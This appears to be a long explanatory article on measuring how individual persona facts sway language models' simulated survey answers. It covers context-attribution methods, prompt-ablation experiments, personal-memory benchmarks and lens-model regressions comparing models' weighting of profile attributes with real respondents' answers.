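The researcher first has to decide what counts as a source. Each of the 32 facts should be one source, and a past survey question should stay together with the man's answer, since neither means much alone. The instructions and the new question should stay in every prompt. In an example by Sengupta and colleagues, a deletion method treated the question as a removable source and assigned it 0.92 of all the credit, because the model couldn't give the answer without it.

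The score is the probability of the answer letter directly after the prompt, with no explanation in between. One run gives the probabilities of all four letters, so the same runs can show which items made each answer more or less likely. The researcher might fit on 128 random deletions and test the fit on another 32.

As an invented result, suppose that the fit for "not too much" has an intercept of −1.0 and these weights:

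| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Never watches programmes about guns | +0.8 |
| Grew up with guns in the house | +0.5 |
| Political moderate | +0.3 |
| Thinks illegal access contributes a great deal to gun violence | −0.6 |
| The other 28 items | 0 |

For the full profile, the intercept and weights add up to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. Without the line about gun programmes, they add up to −0.8, or 31%. The man's view on illegal access has a negative weight, which means it made "not too much" less likely.

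A weight of zero for his religion means that adding a religion term did not improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The religion line may still have a small effect, or LASSO may have assigned its effect to another line, such as his church attendance. To check for such effects, the researcher can delete all 28 zero-weight lines from the full profile at once. If the probability of "not too much" changes a lot, some of those lines mattered.

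### Repeated facts

Overlap is common in ordinary documents too. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long reports and papers in which, for example, a sentence repeats a number from a chart. About a fifth of the questions they examined in one benchmark depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct.

ContextCite, run with 128 deletions on pages of this kind, gave the block of text containing a fact an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared only once. When there were copies elsewhere, the marked block's average rank was 13.0, and its score was about a third as large. The scores of all the copies added up to about the score of a fact that appeared once, so the method had divided the credit among them.

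This happens because, when any one copy is enough, each copy matters only if random deletion has removed all the others. With two copies, that happens in half of the shortened contexts, so each gets half the credit and the total is right. With three copies, it happens in a quarter of them, and the total falls to three-quarters of the real effect. With five copies, the total is less than a third. Shapley values don't have this problem because they always add up to the full effect. In the gun-policy profile, where many items concern guns, adding up ContextCite weights could understate how much the man's experience with guns matters.

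Yuan and colleagues also covered up the facts and asked four models the same questions again, using only questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact had a copy in the input. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct when they covered only the marked location, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every known copy. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the difference was large in all four. Even covering every known copy shows only that the answer depended on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, covering one copy, the other or both can't show which one the model read.

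The natural remedy is to delete all the copies together, but they are hard to find. Covering every block that contained the same key words or numbers removed three times as much text as a more careful model-based search, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies. Finding related items would be even harder in a persona, because "no gun at home" and "never goes to a shooting range" state different facts, yet each makes the other easier to guess. A researcher has to decide which items belong together, ideally before seeing any scores.

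Sengupta and colleagues designed their scoring method, RISE, for repeated context, but their results don't show that it solves the problem. In a test on 20 examples, they measured how much each method's scores split across duplicates, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.50, which was better than a deletion method (0.73) but worse than attention weights (0.29). RISE's rankings were also the least stable of the three in that test, which they attribute to RISE moving credit away from repeated text. In another test on 30 examples, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results to every digit printed.

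### Facts the model could have supplied itself

An item can also get a low score because the model has already learned the same information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests this by comparing models before and after additional training on cybersecurity texts. The researchers built a set of 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three based on texts that the models had not been trained on.

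Trinh and colleagues applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT. If a method's scores didn't depend on prior knowledge, it would rank the passages in the same order before and after the training, and the agreement would be close to 1. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 for all four methods, while two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.3. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model already knew, and concluded that the methods couldn't do this.

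They regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should get credit even if the model already knows its content. A low score for a known fact is still correct as a measure of influence, but it doesn't mean the fact is irrelevant to the question.

A model is unlikely to have learned an anonymous respondent's opinions in training, but it has learned what similar people usually think. An answer that is typical of widowed Catholics over 65 may get a low score because the model would have predicted it anyway, while an unusual answer gets a high one. The scores therefore partly measure how surprising each fact is, given the rest of the profile.

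### Written reasoning and hidden probabilities

Most published tests of these methods score a response or one of its sentences. In opinion prediction, if the response includes written reasoning, a persona fact can then score high even when it barely affects the answer. Suppose the model writes "As a Catholic, he probably…" and then chooses an answer. Removing the religion line from the prompt might reduce the probability of the word "Catholic" from 0.5 to 0.005, which lowers the log probability of the response by 4.6. It might reduce the probability of the answer letter from 0.60 to 0.58, which lowers the log probability by only 0.03, so religion's high score would come almost entirely from the mention.

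ContextCite can also score only the answer letter, with the reasoning before it held fixed. This removes the effect on the wording but measures only each item's direct effect on the answer.

AT2 partly avoids this problem because it can attribute an answer to sentences in the model's reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with a reasoning model on two datasets, one of which consists of opinion questions about global issues. A researcher could attribute the answer to sentences in the reasoning, and then attribute those sentences to persona items. But an item may affect how a sentence is worded without affecting the part that led to the answer, so multiplying the two attribution scores could be misleading.

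To measure the total effect, the researcher has to let the model reason again after every deletion and collect many samples. Closed models that don't reveal answer probabilities also require many samples. AT2 and the sketching method don't work on closed models because they need access to the network's internal calculations. A small open model could score a closed model's response, but Liu and colleagues tested this only with models from the same family.

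Random deletion works well with sampled answers. The researcher can delete a new random set of items for every call, rather than running each shortened profile many times, and record whether the model gave the answer in question. An item's estimated effect is how often that answer appeared with the item minus how often it appeared without it. Every call provides information about all 32 items. With 10,000 calls, the standard error of each effect is at most one percentage point. Leave-one-out would need about 100,000 calls for similar precision, roughly 3,000 for each of 33 prompts.

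The 10,000 calls cover only one person and one question, and they still give only an item's average effect across profiles with about half their items missing. To measure its effect in the full profile, the researcher has to delete it from that profile and sample again, which is practical for the few items with the highest scores.

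## Experiments that add, remove or change facts about a person

If a researcher changes only one line of a prompt and runs the model enough times to average out chance, any remaining difference in the answers comes from that change. Survey researchers can't do this with real people, because they can't change someone's political party and keep the rest of that person's life the same. But each result applies only to the edit and prompt tested. It doesn't separate the effects of overlapping facts or show whether the model's written reasoning describes the cause.

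Few published experiments change just one line of a persona. Most add or remove whole groups of facts and measure accuracy, which shows whether the facts helped but not how many predictions they changed.

### Demographics, ideology and past opinions

Hwang and colleagues ran one of the early comparisons in 2023, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model and 100 people for each of OpinionQA's 15 topics. They used a separate program to turn each survey question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar numbers. The prompt included the person's past answers to the three or eight questions most similar to the new one. Another version included all the available answers, up to 16.

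| Facts in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Demographics and ideology | 0.47 |
| Three closest opinions | 0.51 |
| Eight closest opinions | 0.52 |
| Ideology and eight closest opinions | 0.53 |
| Demographics and eight closest opinions | 0.53 |
| Demographics, ideology and three closest opinions | 0.53 |
| Demographics, ideology and eight closest opinions | 0.54 |
| Demographics, ideology and all opinions | 0.51 |

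Four of these rows can be used to calculate Shapley values for two blocks of facts, with accuracy as the score. Adding demographics and ideology raised accuracy by 0.04 when the prompt was empty and by 0.02 when it already had eight opinions, for a Shapley value of 0.03, the average of the two. Adding the eight opinions raised accuracy by 0.09 when the prompt was empty and by 0.07 when it already had demographics and ideology, for a Shapley value of 0.08. The interaction is −0.02, which suggests a slight overlap between the blocks, but this is uncertain because each accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.01.

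Adding the less similar opinions lowered accuracy from 0.54 to 0.51, about as much as demographics and ideology had raised it. When Hwang and colleagues merged neighbouring answers, such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely", accuracy fell only from 0.70 to 0.69. The extra opinions seem mostly to have moved the model from the right answer to the one next to it.

### One irrelevant attribute

In their test of irrelevant items, Do and colleagues counted changed predictions as well as correct ones. For each of 197 questions about guns, two undergraduates and ChatGPT labelled the respondent's twelve declared attributes as relevant or irrelevant, and the majority label was used. Agreement among the three was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labellers looked at the person's actual answer as well as the question, which may have affected what they considered relevant.

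The researchers first gave the models only the relevant attributes, then added one, three or all of the irrelevant ones. Each prediction was the most common of five sampled replies. With one irrelevant attribute added, ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) changed 30% of its predictions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed 40%. Accuracy fell from 37.6% to 35.5% for ChatGPT and from 26.4% to 24.4% for Llama.

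In counts rather than percentages, ChatGPT got 74 questions right before the addition and 70 after it, while about 59 of its predictions changed. That many predictions could change with so little loss of accuracy if, for example, 20 went from right to wrong, 16 from wrong to right, and 23 from one wrong answer to another. The paper doesn't give the actual breakdown, but changes from right to wrong must outnumber changes from wrong to right by four.

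A net loss of four is also weak evidence that the attribute lowered accuracy. If 36 predictions switched between right and wrong, each equally likely to go either way, a net change of four or more would be common. Adding all the irrelevant attributes lowered accuracy a little further, to 34.4% for ChatGPT and 22.8% for Llama. Llama was never much better than random guessing among four answers.

The 30% and 40% need a baseline too, because sampled answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. For this test, Do and colleagues don't report the share of predictions that change when the same prompt runs twice. Taking the most common of five replies reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. If a model chooses one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the most common answer will differ between two sets of five replies in 27% of cases. With a 90–10 split, it will differ in 2%.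 Some of the changed predictions were probably due to chance, but we can't tell how many without the baseline.

Irrelevant past opinions appeared to harm the models' predictions less. Adding one lowered ChatGPT's score by half a percentage point and Llama's by one and a half. Do and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on declared attributes, or that the opinions counted as irrelevant were in fact relevant. They had counted the eight opinions closest in meaning to the question as relevant and the remaining dozen or so as irrelevant. A belief that the government interferes too much in people's lives shares little wording with a question about gun registration, but it could help to predict the answer. This test led them to filter the items in their own method.

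### Party and name in the European Parliament

Politicians are convenient test subjects because their votes are public. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) had models predict 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. The prompt included a member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of national parties). It also included a speech from each group about the proposal, with the names of people and parties masked.

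They ran every prompt three times, and in 87.1% of cases the model predicted the same vote each time. This suggests that two runs of the same prompt disagreed in roughly 9% of cases. There is no such figure for the gun test.

Kreutner and colleagues compared attributes by giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the name alone, the name with one other attribute, or all the attributes. They measured its predictions with a weighted F1 score, which combines missed votes and false alarms for each type of vote and reaches 1 when every prediction is right. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" would score 0.666. The model scored 0.681 with the name alone, 0.718 with the name and European group, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with all the attributes.

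Adding the party to the name raised the score by 0.041, and adding the group raised it by 0.037. Adding all the attributes together raised it by only 0.047, less than the 0.078 sum of those two gains. This overlap is expected, since a member's national party largely determines the group. Deleting only the party from the full description might therefore have changed the score very little, but this experiment didn't test that. Kreutner and colleagues conclude that the national party is the strongest predictor, in line with political research, but its lead over the group is only 0.004.

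A well-known person's name can supply much of the information in their profile, so leaving out the line that stated the party did not always prevent the model from identifying it. When the prompt contained only a name, the model's reasoning gave the correct European group at least once for 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one.

Kreutner and colleagues also counted how often the written reasoning mentioned each attribute:

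| Attribute | Mentioned when supplied with only the name | Mentioned when all attributes were supplied |
|---|---|---|
| National party | 55.4% | 51.4% |
| European group | 49.4% | 31.1% |
| Country | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Birthplace | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| Age | 2.9% | 0.02% |
| Gender | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The model mentioned a country in 61% of its reasoning texts when the country was the only fact added to the name, but in 17% when the party and group were also included. How often the reasoning mentions a fact therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, just as the fact's influence does.

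When the model had the full description, it mentioned the party and group most often, and these attributes also improved the predictions most. This match is between averages, so it can't show that the reasoning was accurate about any one vote. Nearly half of the texts don't mention the party, and the experiment doesn't show whether the party changed the vote there. Kreutner and colleagues warn against treating the reasoning as the model's decision process, but they suspect that an attribute can influence the vote once the model has written it down, because each new word depends on the earlier ones.

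In another test, they replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then predicted that members of far-left and far-right groups would vote against the proposals far more often, while its predictions for centrist members hardly changed. The effect of the speeches depended on the persona, so a single figure for their influence would be misleading.

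### Changing one attribute at a time

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, come closest to measuring the influence of single facts. They wrote pairs of prompts that ask the same question and differ in one attribute, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. The model has to choose between two answers, A and B, and the effect of the attribute is

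effect = log [p(A) / p(B)] with one value − log [p(A) / p(B)] with the other value

The probabilities come directly from the model, so chance variation between sampled replies doesn't affect the result. The inventory has 57 attributes, including demographics, values, health and daily habits. The questions cover opinions, decisions and social judgments.

They tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair is the same model before and after the training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. This training often strengthened persona effects, but unevenly. In OLMo-3, the first stage of this training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effects of gender for all three question types.

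Zhou and colleagues tested whether a rule for these changes, learned on 181 questions, would hold for 45 new ones. The simplest rule multiplies every effect in the earlier version by the same number. It accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects on questions left out of the fit. Using a separate multiplier for each of the 171 combinations added about three percentage points for OLMo-3 and one for Qwen2.5, but made no reliable difference in the other five pairs.

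Persona effects carry over to new questions only in a narrow sense. To predict the effect of risk tolerance on a new question, the researchers started from its effect on the same question in the earlier version of the model, not from its effect on other questions. A researcher who has measured how risk tolerance changes answers about investments therefore can't use these results to predict how it changes answers about moving abroad.

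The patterns also transferred poorly between models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one pair, adjusted only their overall strength and applied them to another pair. In 40 of 42 transfers, they predicted less accurately than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair. Rewording the prompt also made a pair's old multipliers less accurate than newly fitted ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often did little harm. An audit of one model with one template may therefore need repeating if either changes.

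A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues produced the most important result for long persona lists. They inserted one trait into a full profile, or replaced one field of the profile, and compared the effect with that of the same trait on its own. In the models without assistant training, the trait had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. For example, a trait that alone raises the log odds by 1 would raise a probability from 50% to 73%. Within the profile, the same trait would raise it to between 50.5% and 52.5%.

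An attribute tested alone will probably have a much smaller effect when it is placed in a list of thirty-two. Other facts in the profile may carry the same information, or one sentence may matter less in a long text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out an effect of the sentence's position in the profile. The remaining effects were so small that numerical rounding changed some of the results.

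Zhou and colleagues compared the models with American survey data. The models got the direction of differences between groups right 57% to 70% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that reacted more to personas matched people's answers worse. That version was always the one with more training, so its sensitivity may not have been the cause. Making all its probabilities less extreme removed most of the disadvantage, but couldn't correct the direction of a difference between groups.

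### Attributes that improve the match to a population

In opinion surveys, the useful facts differ from question to question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* compares six ways of choosing five facts for each question, using two American and two German surveys and six open models. From each survey, it uses the ten questions on which answers varied most and the ten on which they varied least. It compares the models' predicted distribution of answers with the real one.

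Personas improved the match however the researchers chose the facts, and the match was better for questions on which people disagreed. Without a persona, the models did better on questions with little disagreement. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model can do well by always predicting it, and facts about the individual can add little. A persona item that doesn't improve accuracy on such a question may still improve it on a more divisive one.

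The best sets of facts were chosen statistically. Some contained the five survey answers that correlated most strongly with the answer to be predicted, and others contained the five most useful to a conventional prediction model. Both kinds did better than sets that the language models had picked after reading only the questions. The comparison favors the statistical methods because they used people's real answers to the target question, which a researcher wouldn't have for a new question.

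The models' choices also varied between runs. Even for the largest Llama model, the fact it chose most often for a question was among its five choices in only 58% of repeated runs, averaged over the questions. When the models instead scored every possible fact for importance, the rankings from separate runs agreed only weakly to moderately.

All five facts changed together from one method to the next, so these results don't isolate the effect of any one fact. They also concern whole populations, not predictions for individuals.

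The same paper cites an experiment by Luz de Araujo and others (2025) that used tasks with objectively correct answers. Irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points, compared with two points in the gun test. Accuracy has much more room to fall when a model is usually right than when it is usually wrong.

### Irrelevant memories in personal assistants

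Many assistants now store facts about their users and add some of them to the prompt when a new request arrives. A user who once said he likes music with a strong beat may later ask for music to help him sleep. The assistant is likely to retrieve the old preference because it also concerns music, and it may then recommend fast songs.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a test built around such cases. Each item pairs a request with a preference, and the model must decide whether the preference should determine the reply, support it alongside general suggestions, or play no part. On items where the preference should play no part, people answered correctly 86% of the time. Four models from 2024 and 2025 did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the prompt reminded them to consider whether the preference applied.

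When a prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people judged all of them correctly in 75% of cases. The models did so in at most 12% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. This score is strict because a single mistake counts as a failure. When each preference was scored separately, people were right 94% of the time and the models between 26% and 57%.

The researchers also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures for single preferences only partly support this. GPT-5 scored 12%, below GPT-4.1's 28% and DeepSeek-V3's 38%, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four, scored lowest at 6%.

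These percentages measure a model's judgment about a preference, which may differ from the preference's influence on its replies. RPEval therefore includes a second part in which the models write replies and another model rates the errors. The models often restricted their suggestions to the stored preference or added suggestions the user had no use for, but they rarely ignored a preference that mattered. The researchers also found direct evidence of influence in one example, where a user asked for a gift for a cat and unrelated preferences in the prompt made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely.

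### Preferences that a model recalls but does not apply

Assistants can also make the opposite mistake and fail to use a relevant fact. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users on 16 systems. Each preference was tested twice, in separate sessions. One test asked about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other made a request that the preference should affect, such as for a spring picnic plan, without mentioning the preference. A system passed the second test if a language model judged that its reply took the preference into account better than a reply from the same model without any memory. This comparison is an ablation of the whole memory.

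The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all past conversations in the prompt, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% of the preferences it recalled when given the full conversations, and on 55% when given short facts that a tool called Mem0 had extracted from those conversations. The models acted least often on preferences about health and therapy, although they recalled the therapy preferences particularly well. A correct answer to "What do you know about me?" is therefore poor evidence that a model will use those facts in later replies.

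In one version of each preference, the user stated it outright. In the second, it was an incidental detail in another task, such as an email to polish. In the third, the system had to infer it from the user's behaviour. Claude recalled 99% of the stated preferences, 49% of the incidental ones and 80% of those it had to infer. Inferring a preference can be easier than recalling an incidental one, probably because the conversations that required inference stayed close to the relevant subject, while the incidental details were easy to miss.

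The researchers then took 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a preference but failed to act on it, and added information to the prompt step by step. Supplying the original conversation fixed 31% of the failures. Another 53% required stating the preference in a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". The remaining 16% failed even then. Because the researchers selected only failures, some of the successes may reflect variation in the replies or in the judge's verdicts. But the share that still failed was similar for all three versions, between 14% and 19%, which suggests that stating a preference clearly does not guarantee that the system will act on it.

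RPEval seems to show models using preferences too much, while this experiment seems to show them using preferences too little. The form of the information may explain much of the difference. RPEval's basic test states the preference plainly in a short prompt, whereas this experiment places it among about 80 pieces of conversation. Persona prompts for opinion prediction usually resemble the RPEval case, with short statements next to the question, so irrelevant items that affect the answer are a bigger concern than relevant ones that don't.

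### A profile against a thousand memories

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HEART-Bench*, compared a description of someone's personality with a record of that person's experiences. They created 11 fictional characters, each with a personality profile and 1,000 written memories. Experts decided how each character would respond to 64 situations, and a model had to pick a character's response from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The wrong options were other characters' responses to the same situation.

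Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of 16 models, scored 25.9% with only an ID and an occupation, 64.9% with 30 relevant memories, 73.0% with the profile, and 77.7% with both. Adding the profile raised accuracy by 47 percentage points without the memories but by only 13 with them. Adding the memories raised it by 39 points without the profile and by 5 with it. Together, the profile and memories added 34 points less than the sum of their separate gains, a far larger overlap than the two points between declared attributes and past opinions in Hwang and colleagues' test.

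Part of this overlap is built into the data, because a language model wrote the memories from the profiles. Real people's experiences don't follow as closely from a description of their personality. The memories also contain useful information that the models missed. Four psychology students who read the same memories scored 80.8% on a sample of 150 questions, while Gemini scored 64.0%.

Peng and colleagues also swapped the memories, much as Wang and colleagues swapped demographic records. On 176 questions, the 16 models averaged 42.6% accuracy with memories that fitted both the character and the situation. They averaged 36.7% with randomly chosen memories from the right character, and 23.5%, slightly below chance, with another character's memories of similar situations. The models were evidently using the content of the memories, since longer prompts alone wouldn't make accuracy depend on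 whose memories the prompts contained.

The 23.5% still understates how much the swapped memories influenced the answers. The models were already close to chance without any memories, so accuracy could not fall much further even if most of their answers changed. A more direct measure would be how often a model chose the response of the character whose memories it had received.

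## Estimating the weight of each fact from thousands of answers

A researcher can also study each fact's influence without editing any prompt, by having a language model answer the same question for thousands of people and fitting a regression to estimate how its answers vary with the facts in their profiles. Psychologists have used this method on human judges since the 1960s. It suits opinion prediction because researchers can fit the same regression to the real people's answers and check whether the model relies on the facts that predict those answers.

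### Cues and their weights

The method comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a judge can't observe the thing in question, such as how well a job candidate will perform, and has to infer it from visible signs called cues, such as grades and references. Each cue has a validity, which is how well it predicts the truth, and a utilisation, which is how much weight it has in the judge's decisions. For cues X₁, X₂ and so on, two regressions estimate these:

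truth = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error

judgment = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + error

The lens model equation then breaks down the judge's accuracy r_a, the correlation between judgments and truth:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_e is the correlation between the truth and its regression prediction, so it is high when the cues predict the truth well. R_s is the correlation between the judgments and their regression prediction, and it is high when the judge applies the same weights every time. The matching index G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it reaches 1 when the judge's cue weights match those in the regression for the truth. C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions and is usually small.

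*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. On average, human judges had a consistency R_s of 0.80, a matching index of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.55. The matching index fell from 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues to 0.71 in tasks with more. A regression fitted to a judge's own decisions would have been more accurate than the judge (0.64 against 0.55), because it applies the judge's weights the same way every time. Psychologists who compared these estimated weights with the weights judges report found that people's insight into their own judgments is "real but partial" (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026).

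In opinion prediction, the truth is a person's survey answer, the judge is the language model and the cues are the persona items.

### How much the facts reveal about people

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how well persona facts, mostly demographics, predict how people rate texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. In the ten datasets studied, these facts explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, and less than 5% in seven of them. By comparison, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

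They then had models answer 21 questions from the 2012 election survey for 600 respondents, with two levels of persona detail. The best model's predictions explained about 81% as much of the variance in people's answers as a regression fitted to those answers did. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained almost none. So if adding a fact doesn't improve a model's accuracy, that may be because the fact reveals little about people's answers.

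Improved accuracy is also an unreliable sign that a model is using the persona facts. In one toxicity dataset, Llama-2-70b's predictions explained 17% of the variance in people's ratings without the persona and 40% with it, although the persona facts themselves explained only about 3%. The regression that produced the 3% figure may have missed some complicated effects, but hardly enough to account for a 23-point gain. The longer prompt probably helped this model, which had no assistant training, in some way unrelated to who the rater was.

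These tests measure accuracy. To estimate how much weight each fact has in a model's answers, a researcher has to fit the lens model's second regression, with those answers as the outcome.

### 14,000 people and their simulated answers

Suchecki and Florès (2026) fitted both regressions in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They drew 14,000 respondents from Round 11 of the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and wrote a profile of 31 attributes for each person. One attribute was the country, nine were circumstances such as age, education, income and health, and 21 were the person's own ratings of values, such as "Caring for nature and the environment: Like me". Two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 attitude questions as each person, with a separate call for each question.

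The study is a preprint from November 2026. Florès founded FlashInsight, a company that offers synthetic samples, and Suchecki works for a consulting and technology company. They state that neither firm had a role in the study. Their advice against using synthetic respondents as stand-ins for individuals does little to help FlashInsight's business. They have released their code and the models' responses.

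For each question, they fitted the same kind of regression separately to the people's answers, Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's, and tested each regression on respondents left out of the fit. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of variance that the regression explains, but it can be high even when a model's answers hardly vary. For example, when asked about interest in politics, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of the profiles, while only 33% of the people gave that answer. The attributes explained 41% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but those answers varied very little.

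Suchecki and Florès therefore used a measure they call absolute explained variance:

AEV = R² × variance of the model's answers / variance of the people's answers

An AEV of 0.5 means that differences between profiles produce half as much variation in the model's answers as there is in total among real people. For interest in politics, GPT-5-mini's AEV was only 0.054, compared with 0.208 for people. These are the averages over all 15 questions:

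| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Absolute explained variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Unexplained variance, on the same scale | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The profile thus produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Random error in people's survey answers is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in R². To explain the whole gap for GPT-5-mini, error would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in people's answers to a typical question.

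Even so, a high AEV doesn't show that a model overestimates how much a fact matters. Suppose half of people value equality, and 60% of them agree with a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else. Whether someone values equality then explains only 4% of the variance in people's answers. A model that estimates these percentages exactly and always gives the more likely answer will say "agree" for everyone who values equality and "disagree" for everyone else. Its AEV will be 1, which is 25 times the figure for people, even though each answer is the best available guess.

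Gemini and GPT-5-mini had to pick one option, and the study doesn't use the probabilities behind their choices, so we can't tell how much of their over-determination comes from reducing those probabilities to a single answer. Over-determination that arises this way may not be a fault in a forecast for one person, but it would still be a serious fault in a simulated population, because people with the same profile disagree far more than the simulated answers suggest.

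### Which facts had the most weight

Suchecki and Florès used Shapley values to divide the explained variance among the attributes, with the regression's R² as the score instead of the probability of an answer. The table shows each group's share of the explained variance, averaged over the 15 questions.

| Attributes | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
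| Nine circumstances | 30.6% | 33.4% | 21.2% |
| 21 personal values | 37.1% | 52.9% | 69.9% |

The shares can mislead without the totals. Country has a much smaller share for Gemini than for people, but it accounts for more variance in absolute terms (0.087, against 0.060 for people) because the total variance in Gemini's answers is so much larger. Only GPT-5-mini's answers varied less by country than people's did, at 0.037. Personal values accounted for a variance of 0.072 in people's answers, 0.310 in Gemini's and 0.351 in GPT-5-mini's.

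The question of whether the government should reduce differences in income shows where this extra weight comes from. Every profile includes a line on how much the person cares "that people are treated equally and have equal opportunities". This line accounted for 67.0% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 47.6% in Gemini's, but only 14.1% in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers, at 35.6%. For GPT-5-mini, the next two attributes were helping others (6.4%) and understanding different people (3.8%), so country accounted for at most 3.8%.

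The equality line explained 23.0% of the total variance in GPT-5-mini's answers but only about 1.3% in people's answers to the same question, a roughly 18-fold difference. All 31 attributes together explained only 9.2% of the variance in people's answers. If the model always chose the likelier answer, that could exaggerate the influence of every fact, but it wouldn't easily explain why equality overtook country.

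Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in other questions that closely matched one of the values. Caring for nature accounted for 69.8% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers about worry over climate change. In answers about personal responsibility for the climate, it accounted for 62.4% for GPT-5-mini, 53.5% for Gemini and 24.9% for people. When no value closely matched the question, other facts had more weight. For example, years of education had the most weight in both models' answers about confidence in one's ability to take part in politics.

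On average over the 15 questions, the leading attribute accounted for about a third of the explained variance in all three sources, so the models did not rely on fewer facts than people's answers would justify. However, the models' leading attribute was more often the one whose wording resembled the question than people's was.

### Did the models weight the facts correctly?

A regression fitted to people's answers predicted those answers with an average correlation of 0.436. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.279 with those of the matching people, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.259. The facts in the profile could therefore have supported much better forecasts than either model made.

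In the lens model, the square root of R² measures a judge's consistency. It is about 0.83 for Gemini and 0.85 for GPT-5-mini, close to the 0.80 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for human judges. This fits Suchecki and Florès's view that the models behave more like judges assessing a person than like respondents answering for themselves. A person predicting 14,000 strangers' answers from these profiles might also give very predictable answers.

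The correlation with the regression's predictions for people was 0.586 for Gemini's answers and 0.549 for GPT-5-mini's. Dividing these by each model's consistency gives a rough matching index of 0.70 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini. Human judges averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues, though probably few of those tasks had as many as 31. Squaring the matching index shows that only about half of the profile-driven variation in Gemini's answers, and two-fifths in GPT-5-mini's, followed the pattern in people's answers. The rest reflected differences between profiles that didn't predict how people answered.

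Suchecki and Florès emphasise a more favourable comparison, in which the models' answers correlate more strongly with the regression's predictions (0.586 and 0.549) than people's own answers do (0.436). But people's answers vary individually in many ways that no profile could predict, which lowers their correlation. Almost any consistent rule with roughly sensible weights would score higher than people on this measure.

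Poor matching also occurs outside surveys. *Represented but misread* (2026) used the lens model equation to study how language models judge whether reviews are truthful. After assistant training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had a correlation of only 0.03 with truthfulness. They did not use first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue, with a correlation of −0.33.

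### Withholding the leading facts

A regression only shows that answers vary with a fact, so Suchecki and Florès also removed facts from the prompt. They first measured chance variation by having GPT-5-mini answer all 15 questions three times for 1,000 of the profiles. Two answers to the same prompt differed in 29.5% of cases. The variance from this was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the profile left unexplained, so running a prompt repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variety among people who share a profile.

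They then drew 1,000 profiles and withheld the three attributes with the largest Shapley shares for each question. For the question on income differences, these were equal treatment, helping others and understanding different people. In one version they deleted the three lines, and in another they kept the lines but replaced the ratings with "not recorded". They ran the full profiles again for comparison.

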